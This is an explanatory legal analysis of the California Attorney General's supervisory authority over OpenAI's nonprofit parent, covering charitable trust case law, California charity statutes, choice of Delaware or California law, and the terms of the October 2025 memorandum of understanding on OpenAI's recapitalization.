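# The California Attorney General's legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit

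## The laws that put charities under the Attorney General's supervision

OpenAI is controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, so California's Attorney General has a say in who owns the company and on what terms. The owners of an ordinary business can decide for themselves whether to sell it, but a change in OpenAI's ownership also involves a charity's property, and the Attorney General is responsible for ensuring that such property keeps serving the purpose for which people gave it. Attorney General Rob Bonta reviewed OpenAI's restructuring on that basis in 2024 and 2025. In a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, he agreed, on conditions, not to oppose it.

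OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and moved its staff, work product and computing resources there. The nonprofit kept control through a management entity it wholly owned. In the recapitalization of October 2025, the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), received shares in it and remained in control.

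"Public benefit corporation" (PBC) means different things in Delaware and California law. A Delaware public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI Group PBC, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it may pay dividends to its shareholders. A California "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is a charity and has no shareholders. In California charity statutes, "public benefit corporations" means charities.

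### How a stated purpose binds a charity's property

The Attorney General's power rests on the doctrine of charitable trust, the legal duty to use property only for the charitable purpose to which it was dedicated. If a trustee misuses property in a private trust, the particular people it is held for can sue. Shareholders can also sue when directors loot a company. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are the public at large or some shifting part of it, such as a hospital's future patients. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California explained that such indefinite beneficiaries ordinarily cannot enforce the trust themselves, and that usually nobody else will take on the burden of a lawsuit. The law therefore makes the Attorney General the public's representative, a practice that goes back to the early common law, the rules judges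 built up case by case.

But many charities are corporations, and a corporation owns its property outright. The court had dealt with that difficulty eleven years earlier, in *In re L. A. County Pioneer Society* (1953). The society was a nonprofit corporation whose articles of incorporation (its founding document) committed it to preserving the early history of Los Angeles County and to "social intercourse and friendship among its members". One member, Emma Stoltenberg, gave it about $53,000, partly during her lifetime and partly through a will that attached no charitable condition. By 1948 fewer than a hundred members remained, and they decided to dissolve the corporation and divide its assets. They changed the bylaws to give themselves ownership rights. They obtained a judgment that no trust existed, in a lawsuit where the society paid both sides' lawyers. Then they converted everything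 to cash, a little over $95,000.

The Attorney General intervened, and the members lost. The court held that a gift to a charitable corporation with no stated use is a gift in trust for the purposes in the corporation's articles. The members could not renounce those purposes and take property the society already had, and a charitable corporation cannot dissolve and distribute its assets among its members. The money went to another historical society, to hold for the same purposes, and not to Stoltenberg's heirs, because she had not reserved a right to its return. The members could not rely on the earlier judgment, because the Attorney General had not been a party to that case.

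Justice Carter dissented, calling the outcome "legalized larceny". In his view the society was a social club of elderly people honoring their own ancestors, and any benefit to the public was incidental. He disputed its classification as a charity, but accepted that members may divide a nonprofit's assets only where it exists for their private benefit. So whether members may divide the assets can depend on whether the nonprofit's stated purposes are charitable.

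Attorneys General have also sued on the theory that the duty can follow property after it leaves the charity. In *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), another case before the same court, the Attorney General sought to impose a charitable trust on real estate that a nonprofit called Medicine Lodge had distributed to its members when it dissolved.

In *Holt*, trustees were accused of departing from a charity's purpose, but not of taking its assets. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons held more than $1.5 million in assets and had trained osteopaths since 1914. In 1961 a majority of its board began turning it into a conventional medical school, with a new name and new accreditation. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The Attorney General sided against the three. His office had reviewed the changes and concluded that they "would not be detrimental to the public interest".

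The court called that test "clearly incorrect". Training conventional doctors may well serve the public, but the college could use its assets only for the purposes for which it had received them. Because the case was still at the pleading stage, the court decided only that the three trustees had a case to argue, and left for trial whether the college had in fact abandoned osteopathy. In a footnote, the court also set aside the question of *cy pres*, the doctrine under which a court may change a charity's purpose in some circumstances.

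*Holt* is both a source of the Attorney General's power over OpenAI and a limit on it. He must judge a restructuring by whether the charity's property stays dedicated to the charity's purpose, not by whether the change would help California's economy or whether he likes the company's products.

### The dedication clause in OpenAI's certificate

OpenAI, Inc. stated its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations quoted the certificate at length in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked Bonta to sue. Under the certificate, the corporation exists "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes", which rules out the sort of argument Justice Carter made. Its specific purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial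 intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", that is, to release it for anyone to use.

Critics of the restructuring relied on the next provision, under which OpenAI, Inc.'s property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes and no part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, officer, member or any private person.

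Under California law, the clause mostly states what the courts would have implied anyway. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group that had urged Bonta to investigate OpenAI fifteen months before the coalition did, cited *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a 1953 California Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, a corporation organized for charitable purposes holds all its assets in trust for those purposes, as if each donor had written the condition into the gift. The clause is still useful evidence because it makes it very hard for OpenAI to argue that its founders meant to leave it free to use its assets for other purposes.

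The doctrine applies to the nonprofit's property, which may include its control of the for-profit arm. In its most recent public filing at the time of Public Citizen's letter, the nonprofit reported assets of about $18.5 million. Investors had valued the for-profit arm at $86 billion in connection with a sale of employees' shares. Public Citizen argued that the nonprofit's figure left out its most consequential asset, which was its ownership and control of the for-profit arm, with a right to future profits. Control of a valuable business probably does count as property. If so, a plan to reduce the charity's control is a plan to dispose of a charitable asset, and the doctrine applies to it. The doctrine does not make the company a charity or turn the investors' shares into charitable property.

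The purpose clause is a looser constraint than the dedication clause. A college of osteopathy that stops teaching osteopathy has clearly abandoned its purpose, but many different activities could count as "technology related to artificial intelligence" that benefits the public, and a board could defend most of them in good faith. In its petition, the coalition looked for a clearer limit in the commitment to open source, which OpenAI later removed from its stated purpose. The coalition called the removal an illegal diversion and argued that assets donated before the amendment could not serve the new mission. *Pioneer Society* gives it some support, since the court there refused to let a later change of bylaws free property that the society already held. But the society's members wanted the property for themselves, whereas OpenAI replaced one charitable purpose with another, and its original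 promise was only to "seek to" open source technology "when applicable". The bar on private benefit has no such qualifiers, so the coalition's complaints about investors' profits and influence are stronger. The petition was also written in April 2025 in response to an earlier plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether.

### What the statutes add

California codified the Attorney General's role in the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act ("the Supervision Act"). Section 12598(a) of the California Government Code, part of the Act, gives the Attorney General "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts in California, ensuring compliance with trusts and articles of incorporation, and protecting the assets of charitable trusts and public benefit corporations (in California, a type of nonprofit). It recognizes the Attorney General's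 "broad powers under common law and California statutory law" to do this. It also gives an expressly non-exhaustive list of statutes the Attorney General may enforce, including the Corporations Code's rules for nonprofits, parts of the Probate Code, and the laws on unfair competition and false advertising.

The Attorney General has primary but not exclusive authority to enforce charitable trusts. In *Holt*, the court rejected the Attorney General's argument that only he could sue to enforce such a trust. It held that a minority of a charity's own board may also sue, with the Attorney General as a necessary party.

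Subdivision (a) is broad, but it does not list forbidden transactions or set a standard for judging a corporate restructuring. For those, the Attorney General must look to the trust doctrine or the more specific statutes.

Under section 12591 of the Government Code, the Attorney General's powers under the Act are "in addition to" those he already had, so he may still have authority where the Act gives him none. The section also bars courts from changing or ending a charitable trust in a case to which the Attorney General is not a party. This rule guards against arrangements like the Pioneer Society's friendly lawsuit, in which the only parties were the people who wanted the money. How far these provisions apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, which was formed in Delaware, depends on OpenAI's ties to California.

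### The Registry of Charities and Fundraisers

The court in *Holt* noted that the Attorney General may not learn of wrongdoing inside a charity, or may not know enough to understand its significance. Either gap makes the power to enforce much less useful, and the Act addresses this problem mainly by requiring charities to register.

According to the California Attorney General's *Charities* page, the office splits the supervision of charities between the Registry of Charities and Fundraisers ("the Registry"), which keeps the records, and the Charitable Trusts Section, its legal and audit side. Charities must register with the Registry and file financial reports every year, with limited exceptions. The Charitable Trusts Section handles evidence of misuse and complaints from the public, investigates charities, and takes them to court.

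Much of what the Registry collects is public, including a charity's federal tax returns, its registration and renewal forms, and its correspondence with the Registry. Public Citizen cited the Registry's file for the purpose OpenAI, Inc. gave when it registered in California, which was research to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That wording is more pointed than the certificate's, but under *Pioneer Society* a court would look first to the certificate, because it is the founding document.

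Under section 12598(e), the Attorney General may also refuse, suspend or revoke a charity's registration when he finds that the charity has violated the Supervision Act. He does not need a court order, though the charity has the procedural rights that California law provides in administrative cases. The California Code of Regulations, under *Grounds for Refusal, Revocation or Suspension*, lists misuse of charitable assets, misleading fundraising and false statements in official filings. According to the California Attorney General's *Delinquency* page, a charity that fails to file complete reports becomes delinquent, and if it does not fix the problem, the Attorney General suspends or revokes its registration.

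Losing good standing has serious consequences. A delinquent, suspended or revoked charity may not operate or solicit donations in California, under the regulation titled *Registrant Must Be In Good Standing to Operate or Solicit*. Suspension and revocation go further, and the details are in *Disclosure and Restrictions on Use of Charitable Assets*, another of the regulations:

- The charity may not spend or distribute any charitable assets without the Attorney General's written approval.
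- Directors, and anyone else directly involved in a forbidden payment, may be personally liable for the money.
- The Attorney General may direct the charity to transfer some or all of its assets to another charity or into a blocked bank account.
- He may demand an accounting that goes back as far as ten years.

If applied to the Foundation, these rules would stop its grants at once. Their effect on its control of the company is less clear, because neither regulation mentions voting its shares or appointing directors, which is how a controlling shareholder exercises control. Read literally, a direction to transfer "some or all" of the assets might include the shares, but that would be an extraordinary use of a rule that appears among provisions on late reports and fundraising.

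A charity's standing with the California Attorney General's Registry reflects its filings, fees and final orders. Under the Attorney General's definitions, a registered charity remains in good standing while its annual report is past due, so long as the Registry has not marked it delinquent. A pending enforcement action by the state's Department of Justice does not change that status either. The Registry does not have to decide whether a charity's plans are faithful to its purpose before renewing its registration, so OpenAI's registration implied no view of the for-profit arm it created in 2019 or of its 2025 recapitalization.

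## Whether the authority reaches a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco

OpenAI, Inc. registered to do business in California on 7 January 2016, a month after its incorporation in Delaware, and registered with the Attorney General's Registry in 2017. According to the *Petition for Attorney General Action*, OpenAI, Inc. also gives a California address in its state filings and federal tax returns. These ties matter because many of California's charity statutes apply only to corporations formed in California, and OpenAI, Inc. is a "foreign corporation", the legal term for one formed outside California, even in another US state.

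The Attorney General can almost certainly supervise and investigate the Foundation, but most of the Corporations Code's rules on notice and consent probably do not apply to it. Which state's law would govern a lawsuit over its assets is an open question, because OpenAI and Bonta settled without asking a court to rule.

### The definition of a charitable corporation

The Supervision Act applies to charitable corporations. FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code § 12582.1* defines the term to cover nonprofits organized under California law for charitable purposes, as well as similar foreign corporations that either do business or hold property in California for those purposes.

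OpenAI's nonprofit clearly does business in California. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, a charity does business in the state if, among other things, it maintains an office, holds board meetings, or has officers or employees working there. The Foundation still has its headquarters in San Francisco, which is enough under the department's test, even though the Foundation might object that its staff moved to the for-profit arm in 2019 and that it has done little business of its own since.

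The property link to California is slightly less clear because the Foundation's main asset is stock in a Delaware company. Delaware's corporation statute treats ownership of such stock as located in Delaware, at least for cases in Delaware's own courts. That might help a charity with no other presence in California contest the Attorney General's authority, but it does not help one headquartered there.

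Section 12581, which the coalition quotes in its petition, also limits the Act to charities that the state or its Attorney General has power to supervise or take enforcement action against. This condition is partly circular, since the Act is itself a source of such powers. But the Attorney General's common-law power over charitable property is older than the Act, so the condition probably adds little here.

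Once the Act applies to a charity, section 12588 allows the Attorney General to investigate whether the charity is carrying out the purposes in its founding document, and to require people to testify under oath and produce records. OpenAI could not have refused to answer Bonta's questions merely because it was a Delaware corporation.

### Which Corporations Code powers apply

The Corporations Code gives the Attorney General less support. Its rules for charities are in Part 2, and many of them apply to "a corporation", which *Corporations Code section 5046* defines for that part as a nonprofit public benefit corporation. FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code § 5060* limits nonprofit public benefit corporations to those organized under Part 2 or brought under it by section 5003(a). A corporation formed elsewhere would most likely come under Part 2 through a specific statute that makes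 it "expressly subject" to that part, a phrase from section 5003(a) in Justia's *2007 California Corporations Code* (2007). OpenAI's founders organized it under Delaware's statute, so Part 2 covers it only where some provision extends to charities formed outside California.

Five provisions matter most for a restructuring:

- Section 5142, in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code § 5142*, lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. The list includes the corporation, its officers and directors, and the Attorney General. The Attorney General's entry does not mention a "corporation", so he could argue that it covers any charitable trust. But the section belongs to Part 2, and the more natural reading limits it to California corporations. He loses little by that, because he can sue under the common law.
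- Under *Corporations Code section 5250*, the Attorney General may examine "a corporation" at any time and sue if it has departed from its purposes. This covers only California corporations, but section 12588 gives him a similar power to investigate the Foundation.
- Section 5820 allows a corporation to ask the Attorney General whether he would oppose a change to its articles as contrary to a charitable trust, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*. It too appears to be for California corporations only. A California charity could have used it before making a change like OpenAI's in 2020, when OpenAI dropped open source from its stated purpose.
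- *Corporations Code section 5913* requires "a corporation" to notify the Attorney General before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. On its wording, it covers only California corporations.
- Section 6010 requires a public benefit corporation to get the Attorney General's written consent for certain mergers. In the text given in the Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in California*, "foreign nonprofit corporation" appears separately, as one of the partners with which a public benefit corporation may sometimes merge without consent. So the section binds California charities, and it would affect a merger with the Foundation only if the other party were one.

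The strongest evidence for this narrow reading comes from the rules on hospitals. Section 5914, in the California Corporations Code's *Health Facilities*, requires a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility to get the Attorney General's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets, or control of them, to a for-profit company. Subdivision (a) covers any nonprofit "defined in Section 5046", and subdivision (d) extends the rule to "any foreign nonprofit corporation that operates or controls a health facility". The legislature would hardly have needed subdivision (d) if section 5046 already covered Delaware charities.

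OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Bonta, points out that section 5914 governs health facilities and does not apply to OpenAI. So California's Attorney General can veto a Delaware charity's sale of a California nursing home, but none of these provisions gives him a veto over OpenAI's recapitalization.

The definition of "corporation" in California's general corporation law follows the same pattern as the one for charities, and the Supreme Court of California has read it the same way. In *Greb v. Diamond International Corp.* (2013), people with asbestos claims wanted to sue a dissolved Delaware corporation. Delaware law barred the claims, so they relied on a provision of the general corporation law that allows suits against dissolved corporations. The court held that the provision did not apply to corporations formed outside California.

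Section 2115 of the California Corporations Code imposes some of the state's corporate rules on out-of-state companies with most of their business in California. It applies when the average of a company's property, payroll and sales factors for California exceeds 50 percent and Californians hold more than half of its voting securities. But the text on FindLaw exempts any "foreign nonprofit corporation", and *Corporations Code section 6910* separately rules out applying section 2115 to foreign corporations under Part 2.

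The best counterargument, based on section 12598 of the California Government Code, seems weak. That section lists the whole of the nonprofit corporation law among the statutes the Attorney General may enforce, and the Supervision Act covers foreign charities, so perhaps he may enforce all of that law against them. But permission to enforce a statute does not ordinarily change whom the statute binds, and the list does not make foreign charities "expressly subject" to anything.

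### The 20-day notice and the 2019 transfer

Section 5913 is the provision most likely to matter in a case like OpenAI's. A charity must give the Attorney General 20 days' written notice before it sells, exchanges or otherwise disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. It does not have to give notice of transactions that are a routine part of its work, or where the Attorney General has agreed in writing to do without it. The section does not let the Attorney General approve or forbid the deal, but the notice gives him time to ask questions and, if necessary, go to court.

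Section 328.1 of Title 11 of the California Code of Regulations defines "substantially all" of a charity's assets as 75 percent or more of their total value. A charity has to give notice if it reaches that threshold by either book value (the value in its accounts) or fair market value.

Suppose a charity has $10 million in cash, plus shares that it carries on its books at $2 million and could sell for $90 million. It wants to exchange the shares for stock in another company. The charity must give notice because the shares make up 90 percent of its assets by market value ($90 million of $100 million), even though they make up only about 17 percent by book value ($2 million of $12 million). Splitting the exchange into two batches of $45 million would not avoid the requirement, because related transactions count as one. Waiting for a large donation to lower the percentage would not avoid it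 either, unless the charity waited long enough, because the test also looks at the assets the charity held at any time in the six months before the notice.

OpenAI's nonprofit similarly reported modest assets in its public filing, while its for-profit arm was worth far more. If the nonprofit had been a California corporation, it would very likely have had to give notice of the October 2025 exchange.

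The coalition cited section 5913 to argue that OpenAI should also have told the Attorney General about the 2019 transfer, which moved most of the nonprofit's operations into the for-profit arm.

This claim conflicts with the definition of "corporation" and with the California Department of Justice's own account, in which the duties to give notice or obtain consent fall on public benefit corporations "formed in California".

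Even if the section did apply, the coalition would have to show that the transfer involved substantially all of the nonprofit's assets. It plausibly did, but OpenAI described it as a transfer of "certain assets", and the nonprofit may have kept some of the almost $50 million in donations and grants it received in 2018. The coalition may also be unable to rely on the 75 percent test, because it is unclear whether the regulation containing it was in force in 2019.

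OpenAI's reply on this point is not very good, though. Its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit received a stake worth the fair market value of what it gave up, based on an independent valuation. That is relevant to whether the charity lost anything, but section 5913 covers fair exchanges too. They also wrote that OpenAI had reported the change to the Attorney General's office, and cited an annual renewal form dated 30 November 2020. But OpenAI had announced the new structure in March 2019, and a form filed 20 months later cannot count as 20 days' advance notice. A better defense would be that section 5913 never applied to OpenAI, but its lawyers did not argue this.

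The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that OpenAI gave notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October, but it does not name the statute that called for the notices. OpenAI completed the exchange on 28 October, 18 days after the first notice. Bonta may have waived the rest of the notice period, or neither side may have thought section 5913 was binding. The memorandum also includes OpenAI's promise to give him 21 days' notice of certain future changes, which is more useful to him if the statute does not already require it.

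### Delaware law or California law

If the Attorney General sued over the Foundation's assets, the court would have to decide which state's law to apply. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation, which is Delaware for the Foundation, governs relations within a corporation, such as how it chooses its directors and what duties they owe. Without the doctrine, a company operating in many states could face conflicting demands about how to run itself.

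The choice between Delaware and California law could affect the result. Delaware holds charities to their purposes, as California does under *Holt*. But in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation largely by corporate law standards, which usually give a disinterested board more discretion than trust law gives a trustee.

In its *Petition for Attorney General Action*, the coalition accepted that Delaware law governs matters like adopting bylaws and holding meetings, but argued that California has the closer connection to the charitable trust because the nonprofit has always had its headquarters and built up its assets there. It relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeals court recognized a "vital limitation" on the internal affairs doctrine where another state has a more significant relationship to the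 parties and the transaction.

In *Lidow*, Alexander Lidow claimed that International Rectifier, a Delaware corporation based in California, had forced him out as chief executive because he complained about possibly illegal or harmful conduct. The company argued that Delaware law applied because removing an officer is an internal affair. The court held that California law governed the claim. It reasoned that this kind of retaliation goes beyond internal governance and affects public interests that California has a vital interest in protecting.

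*Lidow* supports the general principle that a company's Delaware incorporation does not settle every dispute about what its board did, but it is much weaker support for applying California law to a restructuring. The case involved an executive's whistleblower retaliation claim against a business, with no charity and no Attorney General. Who controls OpenAI and what the Foundation should receive in an exchange of shares are much closer to ordinary corporate governance than retaliation is. However, California's interest in charitable property is at least as strong as its interest in how companies treat their executives, and the Attorney General would be suing on behalf of the public.

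A court might apply California law to a claim that assets had left the charitable purpose altogether, and Delaware law to a claim that the directors had accepted too low a price.

The California Department of Justice reads *Lidow* cautiously. It says foreign nonprofits "may be subject to California corporate law", particularly if they have little or no contact with the state of incorporation and vital California interests are at stake, such as protecting assets meant for California beneficiaries. It also cites *Friese v. Superior Court* (2005), in which an appeals court allowed a claim under California's insider-trading law against insiders of a Delaware corporation.

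OpenAI fits this description only in part. The coalition argued, in nearly the same words, that OpenAI had "little to no contact" with Delaware, but by the following month OpenAI was discussing its plans with Delaware's Attorney General. Its mission is to benefit all of humanity, which includes Californians but is not specific to them.

*Lidow* also does little to support applying the Corporations Code provisions to OpenAI. Under the California Supreme Court's analysis in *Greb*, a court would turn to choice of law only if the California statute covered foreign corporations. If section 5913 does not cover them, California's closer connection to OpenAI will not bring OpenAI under it. *Lidow* is more useful for applying the common law of charitable trusts, which is limited by no such definition.

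In a footnote to their letter of 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers declined to address the scope of the Attorney General's authority, the internal affairs doctrine and the choice between California and Delaware law, writing that these were "not profitably addressed in the current posture of productive cooperation". They conceded none of these points and could still raise all three in a lawsuit.

### What the memorandum settles

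Five months later, OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's memorandum, which clearly states California's authority. An opening recital describes the Attorney General's responsibility under the Supervision Act as including foreign nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, "such as the NFP" (the Foundation). Paragraph 6, one of the agreed terms, states that the Foundation "operates and holds charitable assets in California, which benefit the People of California", and requires the board to have the Foundation carry out the purpose in its certificate.

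That wording covers both links in section 12582.1. It also refers to California beneficiaries, whom the department's guide treats as important and OpenAI's mission statement does not mention.

Under paragraph 5, however, the board owes its duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public beneficiaries "in accordance with Delaware law". Even the promise in paragraph 1 to keep the headquarters in California is subject to those duties. This is close to the division the coalition proposed, but it puts more under Delaware law. The coalition's examples of Delaware matters were bylaws and meetings, whereas a board's duty of loyalty can decide whether a transaction was lawful.

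The recital and paragraph 6 make it hard for the Foundation to deny its California ties. Under section 622 of California's Evidence Code, courts conclusively presume that the facts recited in a written instrument are true as between the parties to it. Both sides also agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear disputes under the memorandum, so the Foundation could not easily object to a California court if the Attorney General sued to enforce it.

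But the presumption covers only facts, and the reach of a statute is a question of law. The parties cannot extend section 5913 by agreement, and they did not try to in the recital, which cites only the Government Code. The memorandum also does not bind investors, donors or Delaware's Attorney General. Under paragraph 23, it does not determine either party's rights in any other transaction or litigation, and the California Attorney General reserves all his rights in paragraph 28. If he brought a charitable trust case outside the memorandum, OpenAI could admit every fact in paragraph 6 and still argue that Delaware law governs.

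### Delaware's parallel review

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, separately reviewed the restructuring. She told a federal court about her review in a December 2024 brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the same week as the California memorandum, she issued a Statement of No Objection, with conditions that overlap with California's.

Both officials represent the public's interest in charity, but their authority has different sources. Jennings has authority because Delaware chartered OpenAI, Inc. Its certificate of incorporation and its directors' duties come under Delaware law, so she reviewed whether the transaction was consistent with the charity's purpose and those duties. Bonta's authority comes from the charity's presence and property in California. He oversees the Registry, can investigate under section 12588, and has a signed agreement enforceable in San Francisco.

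Neither Attorney General's decision binds the other. If Bonta had objected and Jennings had not, OpenAI would have had good reason to invoke the internal affairs doctrine and argue that Jennings had already approved the directors' conduct under the law that governs it. Because both agreed not to object, no court had to rule on that argument. The argument would matter most if the Foundation's board later gave up control of the company for a price that only one Attorney General considered fair.

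## Reviewing the restructuring and setting conditions

Bonta probably had no veto over OpenAI's restructuring, so his review depended on what he could find out and what he could get OpenAI to promise. He has strong investigative powers. California's *Government Code section 12588* lets him order any person or organization to provide testimony and records, including a bank, an investor or a former employee as well as the charity. Under *Government Code § 12589*, he issues these orders himself, without first getting a court's permission. But witnesses have to appear only in a county where they live or can be found, so people outside California are probably hard to compel.

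### From the first letter to the change of plan

On 6 December 2024, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI asking how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what its restructuring plan was and what its assets were worth. He cited the clause that irrevocably dedicates those assets to charity, and asked for an answer by 8 January. The letter, which CalMatters reported, is the best-documented early step in the review. The office would not tell CalMatters whether OpenAI had replied. By May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers were writing that they had discussed the facts with the office "in detail", so the office may never have needed a formal order.

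Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced a plan under which the for-profit company would run the whole business and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an advocacy document by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers critical of the restructuring. The Attorney General would also have lost most of his influence over the business, since his authority over it runs through the charity.

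On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course and said the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI attributed the decision partly to its talks with civic leaders and both Attorneys General. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both accounts make their sources look good, and keeping the nonprofit in control may also have suited OpenAI's management. Not For Private Gain pointed to a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

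Still, the Attorneys General had leverage. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed away because of the old structure, and that the investments it had secured were conditional on OpenAI changing that structure soon. A long lawsuit could have cost OpenAI that money even if the company eventually won.

OpenAI gave notice of the revised deal on 10 and 13 October, signed the memorandum on 27 October and closed the deal the next day.

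### Suing, staying silent or setting conditions

Bonta could have sued to stop the deal, said nothing, or agreed not to object in return for commitments.

The coalition wanted the attorney general to sue. Its *Petition for Attorney General Action* asked him to halt the restructuring, account for the full value of the charity's assets and move them to one or more independent nonprofits. Supporters of this approach cited Blue Cross of California, which moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent board would have removed the conflict of interest that critics still complain about. But the case for suing weakened in May, once the nonprofit was set to keep control and receive a large block of shares. A court might have applied Delaware law and deferred to the board. Winning could also have hurt the charity,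 because nearly all its wealth was in a company that needed new investment.

If the Attorney General had said nothing, he would have preserved his rights without appearing to endorse the restructuring. But he would have had no promises about safety and no assured notice of the next major change, because the statutory duty to give notice probably does not bind a Delaware charity.

By setting conditions, Bonta got those promises without having to prove anything in court. The drawback was that the public, and perhaps a future judge, would take his agreement as approval. He was careful to tell Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan, which is a narrower claim than saying the plan was good for the charity. Because his legal position was so uncertain, setting conditions was probably the best of the three options, provided that his office enforces them.

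### Control and safety under the memorandum

The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which is separate from its ordinary shares. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells material assets, issues more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, creates other shares that can vote for directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds the stock, which its board may decide to give up.

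Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, other shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Removal would have been hard at closing, when the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If every share carries one vote and the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would have required Microsoft plus the holders of about 84 percent of the remaining shares. Removal becomes easier if new share issues or sales shrink the Foundation's stake.

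The memorandum's strongest condition concerns safety. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Paragraph 8 instead requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This rule is also in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it is part of the company's governing rules as well as a promise to California.

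The memorandum does not fully define "safety and security issues", though the term includes everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee decides. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The committee can require the company to take precautions, up to halting the release of a model, even when the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a member of the Foundation's board but only an observer on the company's. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters, and the Attorney General must receive a copy. Outsiders will find the details harder to check, because the memorandum defines the committee's authority by reference to a September 2024 board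 resolution that OpenAI had not published. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. He thought its value would depend on who its members were, how active they were and how they were connected to OpenAI.

The terms also required that, within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI has to give the office timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

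### The 21-day notice

Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of its Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

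The Attorney General cannot veto any of these changes under the memorandum, but he has time to ask questions and go to court. The list omits sales of the Foundation's ordinary shares, even though the Foundation could sell them and still control the board, as *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out. The article is advocacy by two members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the restructuring. The list also omits a stock market listing, unless it changes who controls the company. Giving up the Class N stock would probably count as a change of control, but stating this would make the memorandum clearer.

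The 21-day period starts when the notice is filed. Under the California Code of Regulations, a notice that arrives after 5 p.m., or on a weekend or holiday, counts as filed on the next business day. For example, if the Foundation sends notice of a change of control at 5:30 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026, the notice counts as filed on Monday 7 December, and the period ends on 28 December. If the Foundation sends it an hour earlier, the period ends on 25 December.

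The 21 days start only when the notice is complete. The notice has to include all material facts, which under the regulation include any known or expected opposition. If the deal could benefit insiders financially, the material facts also include the price, the estimated fair market value and the alternatives that the board considered. If the Foundation left out a required valuation and supplied it on 16 December 2026, the 21 days would run to 6 January 2027. The office's email acknowledging a notice does not mean that the notice is complete, so the Foundation would be unwise to count from that email.

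Three weeks is very little time to value a company of OpenAI's size. Paragraph 20 helps by letting the Attorney General hire outside experts to review these transactions. It requires the charitable Foundation, rather than the company or its investors, to pay the office's actual, reasonable and direct costs, with no fixed dollar limit.

### What the non-objection rests on

Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, but he did not certify that it was fair. Under paragraph 22, his agreement relied on OpenAI's information and representations, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the Foundation. It was also conditional on nothing material having changed in OpenAI's business, OpenAI having left out no material facts, and the Foundation's board approving the deal. In paragraph 28, he adds that he relied solely on what OpenAI gave him and knew of no facts that contradicted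 it.

If OpenAI misled the Attorney General, he could argue that a condition of his agreement had failed, and he has reserved all his rights. He would be in a weaker position if he had no new facts and had only come to think that the nonprofit's 26 percent stake was too small. Undoing the deal would also be much harder now than stopping it would have been, because employees and investors hold shares in the new company.

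The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI would therefore still be bound by its commitments after a stock market listing, and a future Attorney General would need OpenAI's consent to cancel the agreement and seek a better one. The memorandum sets no fines for a breach. If talks failed, the Attorney General would have to ask the San Francisco court to enforce it.

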